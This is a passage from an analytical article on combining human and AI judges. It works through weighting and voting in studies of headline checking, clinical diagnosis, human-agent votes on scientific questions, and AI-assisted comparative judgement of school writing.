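When the researchers added models in order of their MMLU scores, model panels became less accurate as they grew, because each new model was weaker than those already there and made similar mistakes. A mixed panel of eight contains fewer models than a model-only panel of eight, so it can leave out the weaker ones, which may explain some of its advantage. The top models might have scored above 75.2% in a smaller model-only panel. Abels and Lenaerts do not report how many members of a mixed panel were people, so their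 results do not show what human share works best.

### How far the result extends

A good model working alone is harder to beat than the average model panel. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the joint highest MMLU scores, were right on 72.1% and 70.4% of the headlines on their own. Both did better than every panel that used simple averaging, including the best mixed panel, at 67.8%. With category weights, both types of mixed panel beat both models.

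Those weights require headlines with known answers, and they are specific to each person. A new volunteer has no record, and a panel judging breaking news can learn only from older stories. However, the panel may need few examples. When Abels and colleagues simulated human groups of 36 that learned as they went, the groups using ExpertiseTrees began to beat their best member after 24 headlines. Each person had rated only 16 headlines in each category.

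Learned weights can also improve panels without people. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models estimate the probability of events on a prediction market, and learned how to weight their forecasts from 160 questions with known outcomes. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than simple averages or any individual model. Douven also found that the lead of large commercial models over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions resolved after all the models' training data ended. Some of the headlines in Abels and Lenaerts's test came from a collection published in 2018, so their models may have seen the genuine versions in training. On new headlines, the models might be less accurate and human members more valuable.

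Another way to reduce bias is to choose different models for different questions and let them confer. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, trained a program to pick the models least likely to give a stereotyped answer to each question. One of the chosen models then drafted a joint answer for the others to approve. With seven models, the score for age bias was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a single chosen model. The questions were deliberately written with too little information, so the right answer was always that nobody could tell. This method is harder to apply to judging headlines, because a panel that always declined to answer would be unbiased but wouldn't identify which headlines are real.

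## Physicians and language models diagnosing the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested mixed panels on medical diagnosis. Unlike judging whether a headline is real or altered, diagnosis is open-ended, with thousands of possible diseases. Adding one physician improved the results of all five language models tested, although four of the five did better on their own than the average physician. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and it is less clear that a physician would improve the results of today's much stronger models.

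### How separate answers become one ranking

The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians practise on short written case descriptions called vignettes. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example. A 40-year-old woman has had worsening chest pain for two weeks, with a cough and fever. Her history includes recent construction in Ohio, and her chest X-ray is normal.

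In all, 3,669 physicians, most of them still in training, gave 40,762 answers to 2,133 case vignettes. Each answer was a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same text to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses in order. Each case's author had set the correct answer beforehand, and an editorial board of licensed medical professionals had vetted it.

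Before these answers could be counted, a program had to identify which ones meant the same disease. It looked up each diagnosis in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue that gives every medical concept a code and lists its synonyms. After standardising plurals, spelling and abbreviations, the program found an exact match for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it chose the catalogue entry closest in meaning. The researchers checked this second method on diagnoses that already had an exact match, and the two methods agreed 99.4% of the time. That check covers only the easier names, so a correct diagnosis could still count as a miss if the program matched a harder name to the wrong entry.

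Each diagnosis then earned points from every member who listed it. A member's first choice earned that member's full weight, the second choice half of it, the third choice a third, and so on:

score of a diagnosis = Σ (member's weight / rank the member gave it)

The panel's answer is the list of diagnoses in order of total score.

The weights came from training cases. Every member starts with a weight of 1. If a panel has n members and S of them are right on a training case, each member who was right gains

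(n − S) / n

and the others gain nothing. On a panel of four, a member who alone is right gains 0.75, and if all four are right nobody gains. The rule therefore rewards members for being right when others are wrong. Unlike log-odds weights, these weights never fall, so even a member who guesses keeps some say. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested the panels on the other four fifths, and repeated this with different splits.

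### One weight for every physician

Each model answered every case, so the researchers gave each its own weight. The average physician answered about 11 cases, only about two of which would fall in the fifth of cases used for training. That was too few to judge any one physician's accuracy, so the researchers gave all physicians the same weight, based on their average performance, regardless of individual skill. Separate weights for senior and junior doctors would probably have changed little, because the two groups performed similarly.

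Suppose two physicians and two models answer the Ohio case, and training has given each physician a weight of 1.0, model A 1.8 and model B 1.2. The weights and answers are invented. Each cell shows the points a member gives a diagnosis, with the member's rank for that diagnosis in brackets.

| Diagnosis | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 1.0 (1st) | 1.0 (1st) | 0.9 (2nd) | 0.4 (3rd) | 3.3 |
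| Pneumonia | – | – | 1.8 (1st) | 1.2 (1st) | 3.0 |
| Asthma | 0.5 (2nd) | – | – | 0.6 (2nd) | 1.1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | – | – | 0.6 (3rd) | – | 0.6 |
| Bronchitis | – | 0.5 (2nd) | – | – | 0.5 |

Histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that people can catch from disturbed soil, comes first even though the physicians hold only 40% of the weight and both models ranked pneumonia first. If only first choices counted, pneumonia would win by 3.0 to 2.0. Histoplasmosis wins because the models also included it lower in their rankings. Each physician's vote is decisive, since pneumonia would have won if either had named it instead.

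The physicians share one weight regardless of their individual records, which affects the outcome if physician 2 doesn't mention histoplasmosis. Physician 1 then loses by 2.3 to 3.0. With a personal weight of 1.8, equal to model A's, physician 1 would win by 3.1 to 3.0 without a colleague's help.

Members who list more diagnoses also give out more points. A list of five is worth a total of 2.28 times the member's weight, while a single diagnosis is worth just the weight. The models always had five places to fill and physicians could stop at one, so the physicians' share of the points may be smaller than their share of the weight.

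### Replacing physicians and adding them

Zöller and colleagues measured how often the correct diagnosis was first on the panel's list (top-1), in the first three (top-3) or in the first five (top-5). The 2024 version of their paper gives these figures for the models without physicians.

| Models | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 23.1% | 39.2% | 44.8% |
| Mistral Large | 38.7% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
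| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8% | 51.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| All five combined | 48.2% | 65.5% | 71.8% |

The five models combined included the correct diagnosis in their top five 6.8 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Opus alone, but ranked it first half a point less often.

One test replaced a physician on a panel with a model. This improved the panel's results if the model was one of the best two, and sometimes if it was the third or fourth best, depending on the size of the panel and the measure. Replacing a physician with the combined list of all five models also helped, though that puts five models in one physician's place. Llama 2 70B was worse than the average physician, but adding it to a panel without removing anyone still usually improved the results slightly.

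The researchers also added physicians to one model or to all five. Adding one physician improved the results, and adding more improved them further. The weakest model gained the most and the best model the least. For top-3 and top-5, physicians did at least as well with all five models as with the best one alone. For top-1, whether all five models or the best one worked better depended on how many physicians were on the panel. Because adding physicians also enlarges the panel, these comparisons show that physicians add something to the models, but not that a physician adds more than a sixth model would.

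Pooling helped the physicians more than the models. The average physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, and five physicians combined listed it in 78%. The five models averaged 57% individually and reached 72% combined. Part of the physicians' gain may come from list length, because combining five short lists can fill places that a single physician left empty. Still, the five physicians combined did better than the five models combined on nearly the same set of cases, even though the models' combined list beat 85% of individual physicians.

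The results held in each of the five most common specialties, including cardiology and neurology. They also held for medical students, who were less accurate than physicians. Mixed panels of students and models outperformed individual physicians and some groups of physicians.

### Diagnoses that the models missed

The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place, and five physicians combined had listed it 55% to 65% of the time. When a physician missed the diagnosis, a model had listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

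People and models make partly different errors, which is how Zöller and colleagues explain the success of mixed panels, but cases that were hard for one also tended to be hard for the other. Physicians found the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in at most 38% of the cases that a model had missed. The published percentages imply a phi correlation of about 0.3 between a physician's misses and a model's, not far below the average of 0.39 among the nine AI judges on MNLI, though the tasks are very different.

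When both members of a pair were wrong, two models ranked the same wrong disease first more often than a physician and a model did. SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses can be spread across many diseases, while correct ones get points from several members. The spread of wrong answers also protected AI panels from errors on competition mathematics.

The percentages also allow an estimate of how much one physician can influence a two-member panel with the best model. Only the physician had the right diagnosis in about 10% of all cases, and only the model had it in about 25%. On a panel of two, the training rule adds to a member's weight only when the other member is wrong and that member is right, so for the top-5 measure the model would end up with about 2.4 times the physician's weight. The model's five diagnoses would score 2.4, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.48, and the physician's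 first choice would score 1.0. The physician could never change which diagnosis came first, because even if the physician's first choice was the model's second, that diagnosis would total only 2.2.

If the physician's first choice was not on the model's list, it would enter the joint list in third place and push out the model's fifth suggestion. This exchange is worthwhile because the physician's first choice was correct and missing from the model's list in about 7% of all cases, whereas Claude 3 Opus's fourth and fifth suggestions together were correct in only 3%. The researchers learned separate weights for top-1, where a physician can move the model's second choice into first place if the model's weight is less than twice the physician's.

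### Written cases and simulated groups

The researchers in this study assembled the panels afterwards from answers that physicians and models had given separately, so panel members could not persuade or mislead one another. The cases were text only, with any that contained images removed. Someone had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided what to write down, which is much of a physician's work.

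The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over very common or very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why physicians did so poorly on the vignettes, and that the gains from combining members are therefore probably the most a clinic could expect. Two of the paper's authors have a financial interest in the Human Diagnosis Project.

### Do physicians still add accuracy to stronger models?

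Models have since moved well ahead of physicians on written cases. In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model identified the diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for physicians, and its lead was largest when the least patient information was available. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the model saw only text, while clinicians also use images, sounds and a patient's manner. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts, with no human members, and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

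These comparisons show who is better alone. A physician who is worse than a model can still improve a panel, as Zöller and colleagues found, so the more relevant studies are those that combine the two. Most of them let the physician see the model's answer and then decide, and the results are mixed:

| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with 50 physicians (2024) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above physicians without AI |
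| Randomised trial with 70 clinicians | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Comparison with 46 physicians (2026) | 70.8% | 82.6% | – |

The first row comes from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which describes a trial that scored physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. Access to a model did not significantly change their scores. *From Tool to Teammate* describes the second trial, in which the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first. Both scores were lower than the AI's 90%, but not significantly, so the trial gives no sign that the clinicians added accuracy and does not establish that they reduced it.

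The third study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), looked at cases where the physician and the model disagreed. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64.3% of the time. Those who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. Physicians could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but in about a third of the cases where only they had been right, they gave up a correct answer that separate voting would have preserved.

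Reviews of many such experiments found similar results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems. The combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at a task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

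This evidence counts against giving a physician the final decision over a stronger model, because the physician can discard a correct AI diagnosis. That can't happen on Zöller and colleagues' panels, which add up independent answers, so a physician can only add points to a list. None of these later results shows what physicians would add to that scoring method with current models.

The gain from adding a physician would probably be smaller with a more accurate model, partly because of the weights. Suppose a model lists the correct diagnosis in 90% of cases, and a physician who is right in 51% of all cases finds the diagnosis in 30% of those the model misses. The physician could then supply a missing diagnosis in 3% of all cases, compared with 10% when paired with the best of the older models. But the training rule would give the model more than ten times the physician's weight. Once the model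 has more than five times the physician's weight, even its fifth suggestion outscores the physician's first choice. The physician then can't add a new diagnosis to a list of five, so the group would still miss those 3% of cases.

Zöller and colleagues propose calling in another expert only when the first physician disagrees with the models or is unsure. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that health systems should first audit whether their clinicians and models fail on the same cases, because a second reader who makes the same mistakes adds no safety.

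A model can also read the physicians' opinions before answering, but then their mistakes influence it too. *ROUNDS* (2026) showed models the written opinions of a panel of five clinicians. On 50 selected cases, Claude Sonnet was right 96% of the time when four of the five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis, and 62% when only one did.

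## Researchers and AI agents voting on the most important scientific questions

Zöller and colleagues could set weights from past accuracy because each medical case in their study had a correct diagnosis, but there is no known correct answer to which scientific questions matter most. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents vote on this, and decided in advance to count each professor's vote seven times as much as an agent's. This gave people 70% of the weight in the last vote, but by then only 30 of the original 600 candidate questions were left, and AI models had proposed all of them.

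### From 600 candidates to two winners

Zhao and colleagues set out to list the top ten scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the top ten questions for 2026. Each list has two entries from each of five fields: AI, physics, chemistry, biology and economics. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, received material on fast-growing research topics from a database of publications and from web searches. Each model proposed 100 candidates and then voted for 100 of the combined 600. People and AI agents then voted in two rounds.

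| Stage | People | AI voters | Ballot | Human share | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model vote | none | 6 models | 100 votes each | 0% | 100 |
| Graduate round | 30 at graduate-student level | 70 agents | any number of approvals | 30% | 30 |
| Professor round | 10 professors, each with a weight of 7 | 30 agents | 10 votes each | 70% | 10 |

The two candidates with the most points in the professor round went on the final list. The agents in both rounds were all instances of OpenAI's GPT-5. Another GPT-5 agent gave each of them a role, a specialty and a background, at graduate level for one round and professor level for the other.

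In AI, the winning questions were how models can keep learning as their environment changes and how to make their reasoning steps verifiable. The question about continual learning received 81 votes in the graduate round, so at least 51 agents and 11 people must have approved it.

### What the sevenfold weight changes

Suppose that a share h of the people and a share a of the agents vote for a candidate. Its score is then

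graduate round: 30h + 70a

professor round: 70h + 30a

The professor round reverses the balance between people and agents. Without the extra weight, the professors would have had 10 of the 40 votes, a human share of 25%.

| Who votes for the candidate | Graduate round | Professor round | Professor round without extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person, no agents | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Every agent, no people | 70 | 30 | 30 |
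| 70% of people, no agents | 21 | 49 | 7 |
| 60% of people, 60% of agents | 60 | 60 | 24 |

One question in the AI field, which asked how to build standards for evaluating AI that apply across domains and reflect real-world reliability, had the support shown in the third row. In the professor round, it received seven votes from professors and none from agents. This gave it 49 points, more than the 30 a candidate would get if every agent and no professor voted for it. Without the extra weight on professors' votes, it would have had 7 points. The average candidate had 33 points with the weight and would have had 13 without it, so the weight moved this question from well below average to well above. It still missed the final list because the two winners scored at least as highly.

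Zhao and colleagues say they raised the professors' weight to give priority to expert judgement, but they do not explain why they chose seven or report results for other ratios. The ratio could change the outcome. With a weight of four, the evaluation question would have had 28 points and lost to a candidate with only the agents' support; with five, it would have had 35 and won. Recounting the same ballots with different weights would show how many places on the shortlist depend on the ratio. The leading AI breakthrough, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, would win at any ratio because it came first among both professors and agents.

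Each professor's vote has a weight of seven, so the professors can control the result if they agree. If all ten vote for the same ten candidates, each of those candidates gets at least 70 points and no other candidate can get more than 30. When the professors disagree, the agents matter more. The professors have 100 votes to spread over 30 candidates, an average of 3.3 votes, or 23 points, per candidate. Support from all 30 agents is worth slightly more than four professors' votes, which is often enough to decide whether a candidate makes the top ten.

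### One model with 70 votes

Zhao and colleagues used six models to propose candidate questions so that no single model's biases would dominate. They did not take the same precaution with the voting agents, and GPT-5, one of the six proposers, cast 70% of the ballots in the graduate round.

If all 70 agents approved the same candidates, those candidates would each have at least 70 votes, and the others would have at most 30. The 30 people's influence would depend on how many candidates the agents approved. If the agents approved 50, the people would decide which 30 of those made the shortlist. If the agents approved 20, all 20 would make the shortlist and the people would fill the other ten places. If the agents approved exactly 30, no human vote could change the shortlist.

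The agents had different roles, and Zhao and colleagues used a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. Randomness alone probably adds little variety. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes simulations of individual voters in which each model voted five times on behalf of the same person. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the error rate for the worst-represented group.

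In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions, with and without assigned characters. A one-sentence role, such as being an elementary school teacher, widened the range of opinions in all seven models, while increasing the randomness setting had a negligible effect. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the role did not consistently widen the range further, and narrowed it in some models. The specialties given to the GPT-5 agents therefore probably made their opinions more varied. However, Yao measured opinions in written answers, and agents who give different reasons can still vote the same way.

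Voting can also hide the variety that roles create. In one pilot test in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), each simulated person had only one demographic attribute, such as being female. The agents tended to converge on the same typical answer, and voting strengthened that answer at the expense of minority views. Zhao and colleagues' agents had fuller descriptions, but even realistic descriptions do not make models' answers as varied as people's. When *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 real participants in an experiment, the models were still significantly worse than people at giving different answers from one another when the task required it.

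Using different models seems to work better than giving one model different instructions. In the product-listing study by Scarinci and colleagues, a panel of three models with one prompt each was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families. Even if the 70 agents' votes were no more alike than those judges' votes, the same formula would give the agents only about 2.5 effective votes.

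The voting on the evaluation question suggests that the agents shared preferences. All 30 professor-level agents left it off their ballots, despite their different specialties. If each had chosen ten of the 30 candidate questions at random, the chance that all of them would omit it would have been about one in 190,000.

### Who chooses the shortlist

The professors had the most weight in the round with the fewest candidates. The six models had already removed 500 of the 600 candidates without any human votes, and the graduate round had removed another 70 with a human share of 30%. The professors could not bring back any of those 570 candidates or add one that no model had proposed.

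The graduate round was harder to survive for candidates that people liked than for those that agents liked. If a candidate needed 50 votes, the 70 agents could carry it through without any human support, but approval from all 30 people would leave it 20 votes short.

Barberà and Coelho (2010) studied this division of power in appointments. In the procedure they analysed, which many countries use, a committee votes on a list of k names and someone outside the committee appoints one of them. The size of k helps balance the committee's power against the chooser's. If k is one, the committee makes the appointment, and if every candidate is on the list, the chooser does. A graduate round in *HybridQuestion* that kept 60 candidate questions instead of 30 would therefore have given the professors more power.

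The number of votes each member has when drawing up the list also matters. *Balancing the power to appoint officers* (Barberà and Coelho, 2017) examines it together with the length of the list. With unlimited approvals, 70 like-minded agents can fill all 30 places. If each voter had only ten votes and all the agents chose the same ten candidates, those candidates would take ten places and the people's votes would decide the other 20.

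An unlimited ballot can also help a candidate that people favour, because agents can approve it without giving up a vote for another. The evaluation question may be an example. Some agents must have approved it in the graduate round, unless a question could advance with 30 votes or fewer. In the professor round, where each agent had only ten votes, no agent chose it.

The human share of 30% is also only a rough guide to influence when voters can approve any number of candidates, because that number changes how much a ballot affects the ranking. A voter who approves 20 of 100 candidates favors each of those 20 over the other 80, which makes 1,600 pairwise preferences. Approving 50 makes 2,500. *LLM Voting* (2024) found that people and models approved significantly different numbers of projects in a participatory budgeting experiment, where voters choose how to spend public money. Zhao and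 colleagues do not report how many candidates each group approved, so their human members may have had more or less than 30% of the influence.

Moving the professor round earlier would not solve the problem by itself. If the professors and their agents had cut the 100 candidates to 30, the evaluation question's level of support would have earned it 49 points, but the same support in a later graduate round would have earned only 21. People would have had more say over the shortlist but less over the winners. To give people more influence throughout, the organisers could let them propose candidates, reserve some places on each shortlist for their choices, or count all copies of one model as a single vote.

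### Did "professor-level" agents agree better with people?

Zhao and colleagues compared how people and agents in the AI field spread their votes across the candidates. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two groups divide their votes in the same proportions. If p and q are the shares of the two groups' votes that go to a candidate, and m is the average of p and q, then

distance = √( ½ Σ [ p log(p/m) + q log(q/m) ] )

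where the sum runs over all candidates. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives an intuitive meaning for the quantity under the square root. If someone draws one vote at random from one of the two groups, it measures how much that vote reveals about which group it came from. With base-two logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, two groups that split 70–30 and 30–70 between two candidates are about 0.34 apart, and groups that split 62–38 and 38–62 are about 0.20 apart.

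| Distance between people and agents | Graduate round | Professor round |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Questions | 0.370 | 0.352 |

Because both distances fell, Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents match people's judgements better when they simulate professors than when they simulate graduate students. But other things also changed between the rounds. Professors replaced the graduate-level people, and they might have agreed more with GPT-5 whatever role it simulated. The ballot changed from unlimited approvals to ten votes. The graduate round had also cut the candidates from 100 to 30 by removing those with the least combined support. Candidates that people liked and agents did not were likely to be removed, which could make the two groups look more alike even if no voter had changed their mind.

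The drop in distance was also much larger for breakthroughs (47%) than for questions (5%), although the agents' described level changed in the same way for both lists. If that description were the main cause of the drop, it would have to affect how agents judge past achievements but barely affect how they judge future questions.

Other experiments suggest that telling a model it is an expert has little effect on its accuracy. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on difficult academic questions. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, although roles with little knowledge, such as a layperson, often reduced it. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks. Each step up in the described level of education raised scores by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but the graduate-level description did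 not fit the upward pattern. These tests had correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model will share professors' views of what is important.

A direct test would be easy to run. The researchers could give graduate-level agents the same 30 candidate questions and ten-vote ballots, then compare both sets of agents with the same ten professors.

Comparing breakthroughs with questions within the professor round is more informative, because the ballots and types of voter were the same. In that round, the distance between people and agents was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to breakthroughs being matters of record, whereas the value of a future question is more subjective. They describe the distance as consistently lower for breakthroughs, but in the graduate round it was slightly higher.

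Some distance would appear by chance even if professors and agents had identical preferences, because the professors cast only 100 votes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derived a formula for this effect. If two groups cast n₁ and n₂ independent votes over B candidates, the average value of the squared distance, using natural logarithms, is about

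(B − 1)/8 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 30 candidates, 100 votes from professors and 300 from agents, the formula gives 0.048, or a distance of 0.22. Adjusting for each voter choosing ten different candidates lowers the distance to about 0.18, or 0.22 with base-two logarithms. These figures are rough because the formula works best with at least five expected votes per candidate, and the professors averaged 3.3. They suggest that the professors and agents differed on breakthroughs by no more than two groups with the same preferences might. On questions, the distance of 0.352 is well above the chance level, so they probably had different priorities.

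## School writing assessment in which AI makes most of the judgements

In *HybridQuestion*, each professor's vote counted seven times as much as an agent's. No More Marking, a British company that assesses pupils' writing, mentions no extra weight for teachers in its descriptions of the scoring. It recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers 10%. The company works with about 2,500 schools, and by June 2026 it had assessed about 500,000 pieces of writing with a mix of human and AI judges.

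### From pairs of scripts to a scale

The method is comparative judgement, in which a judge sees two pieces of writing side by side and picks the better one. A statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each piece. No More Marking relied on human judges alone until 2025. It had first tried asking language models to mark one piece at a time, but according to its *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, those marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' scores on another assessment. For human comparative judgement, the correlation is usually above 0.7.

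The AI first transcribes the pupils' handwriting, and a language model then compares two pieces of writing using criteria in its prompt. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports that in the first trial, the AI judged every pair twice to remove its tendency to favour a piece because of its position.

No More Marking's *Setting your human judging quota with AI tasks*, updated in January 2026, gives a default of 90% AI judging, which schools can adjust with a slider. In September 2026, No More Marking still let schools choose how much AI to use. A school that doubts a result can also remove all the AI judgements afterwards and have teachers judge the work again.

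No More Marking recommends ten judgements per script. Each judgement compares two scripts, so each script appears in 20 comparisons, 18 by the AI and two by teachers. The company's *What is AI-Enhanced Comparative Judgement (CJ)?* explains that all the comparisons go into one statistical model.

The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If scripts A and B have scores a and b, then

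chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A script's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two scripts with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of one point raises the stronger script's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), No More Marking's director of education and chief executive, describe the reliability of the company's results with a statistic from the Rasch model. That model takes the same form as this one when applied to pairs.

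A computer fits the model by adjusting the scores until each script's expected number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its actual number. A simple win rate would ignore the strength of the opponents. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which win rates did almost as well as Bradley–Terry scores when judges compared every item with every other, but slightly worse when they saw only some of the pairs. Judging in schools also covers only some of the pairs, since a year group of 269 pupils has 36,046 possible pairs and ten judgements per script would cover at most 2,690.

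### What two human judgements can change

A win adds the same amount to a script's total whether a teacher or the AI awarded it. Suppose a script's opponents are all equally good, and AI judges prefer the script 75% of the time but teachers only 25%. On average, it would win 13.5 of its 18 AI comparisons and 0.5 of its two human ones, or 14 out of 20.

| Judgements used | Share won | Score relative to opponents |
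|---|---|---|
| 18 by AI | 75% | +1.10 |
| 2 by teachers | 25% | −1.10 |
| All 20 | 70% | +0.85 |

The AI rates this script clearly better than its opponents, while the teachers rate it clearly worse. Including the teachers lowers the score by 0.25, about 11% of the gap between the AI's and the teachers' ratings. With 20 comparisons, the score has a standard error of about 0.49, so the teachers' disagreement moves it by only about half a standard error.

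Human votes still have some effect on every script's score, whereas on a panel that decides by majority they can leave the result unchanged. A script that wins 14 of its 18 AI comparisons scores +0.85 if both teachers reject it and +1.39 if both prefer it. That difference is only slightly more than one standard error.

Counting each teacher's choice nine times would give the two sides equal weight and put the script in the table level with its opponents. But half of its score would then depend on two quick choices, perhaps by the same teacher. Another approach is to estimate how reliable each judge is. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extended the Bradley–Terry model to do this from the comparisons alone, and got better rankings from panels of language models than by averaging. The judges it rated as reliable tended to be consistent, for example by rarely preferring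 A to B, B to C and then C to A. On a mixed panel, this method might well give teachers less weight, because people are usually less consistent than AI judges.

### Teachers' judgements as a check

In a blog post quoted by Schools Week, Christodoulou and Wheadon wrote that an assessment could run with no human judges. They advised against doing this routinely, because human judgements keep validating the AI and keep teachers engaged with pupils' writing. Both reasons would apply even if the teachers' judgements didn't change the scores.

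For the check, the company compares each teacher's choice with the final scores of the two pieces. If the teacher chose the lower-scoring piece, this counts as a disagreement, and the gap between the scores is its size. Schools receive a list with the largest disagreements first. No More Marking's *What to do if you spot an AI error* tells them to delete any clearly wrong decisions and judge the script again.

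This can change a score much more than the teachers' original votes did. If the school in the example replaces the 18 AI judgements with 18 by teachers, who again prefer the script 25% of the time, the script's score falls from +0.85 to −1.10. That is nearly eight times the change made by the teachers' two original votes.

A teacher's choice mainly affects the two scripts in that pair when it is counted as a vote. Using the choice to check the AI can also reveal a problem that affects other scripts, because it adds to the evidence about how the AI judges in general. The company can then change the AI's instructions for everyone.

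No More Marking's *AI handwriting transcriptions* explains that AI that transcribes handwriting can turn a young child's loops and dots into a complex sentence, so that an unreadable script beats much better ones. Every AI comparison based on that transcript has the same error, so adding more comparisons would only make the wrong score look more certain. A teacher who looks at the page can see the problem. For this reason, the company does not use AI to judge the writing of Year 1 pupils, who are five or six years old. No More Marking's *AI-enhanced CJ* says that human judges can now read the AI's transcript instead of difficult handwriting. This prevents untidy writing from biasing them, but a teacher who reads only the transcript may miss the AI's mistakes.

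Two human comparisons can catch only large errors. If a script's score implies a 75% chance of winning each comparison, it will lose both one time in 16 even if teachers and the AI have the same standards. If its score implies a 95% chance, it should lose both only one time in 400, so a double loss is a strong reason to recheck the score.

The company also highlights scripts with a high "infit", a statistic that measures how much judges disagreed about a script, and says that this should reveal all AI errors. The usual formula compares each result with the chance the statistical model gave it, regardless of who made the choice. In the example with equally good opponents, infit is exactly 1, its expected value, even if both teachers rejected a script that the AI usually preferred. Comparing the script's win rate among teachers with its win rate among AI judgements would reveal this disagreement.

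No More Marking also uses the AI to check the teachers. Its *Monitoring AI Agreement* recommends judging each teacher's decisions by how often they agree with the AI, because most teachers now make too few judgements for the older statistic to work. A teacher who keeps noticing a real fault in the AI would score badly. The tenth of judgements made by teachers is a useful check on the AI only if someone considers that the teacher may be right when the two disagree.

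### How often teachers and the AI agree

All the figures in this table come from No More Marking.

| Assessment | Pupils or scripts | Human judgements | Agreement with final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 trial | 5,251 | 3,640 | 81% |
| Year 6 trial | 3,851 | 3,825 | 82% |
| Years 7, 8 and 9 | about 70,000 | 133,983 | 83% |
| History | just over 4,000 | not reported | 77% |
| One Year 9 class | 26 | 26 | 62% |

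The company puts agreement between human judges at about 85% to 87%. The AI comes close to this on writing, but less so on history. The measure slightly favours the AI because No More Marking calculates the final scores from human and AI judgements together, so each teacher's choice has helped to raise the score of the piece they preferred.

Most disagreements were small. Scores run from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40. In the largest assessment, described in No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, teachers chose the lower-scoring piece 22,913 times. The two pieces were within 15 points of each other in half of these cases and within 45 points in 90%. They were more than 80 points (two standard deviations) apart in only 324 cases, or 0.24% of all human judgements. In the smaller Year 6 trial, reported in No More Marking's *Can AI assist the Comparative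 Judgement of primary writing?*, 21 judgements, or 0.5%, were disagreements of more than 80 points.

No More Marking reviewed the large disagreements and asked schools to do the same. In 2025, its *Can you find the AI howler?* reported that every large disagreement came from a human mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or marking down untidy handwriting. By March 2026, the company acknowledged in its advice to schools that the AI had made a small number of errors, typically on unusual scripts such as a very short answer to an essay task.

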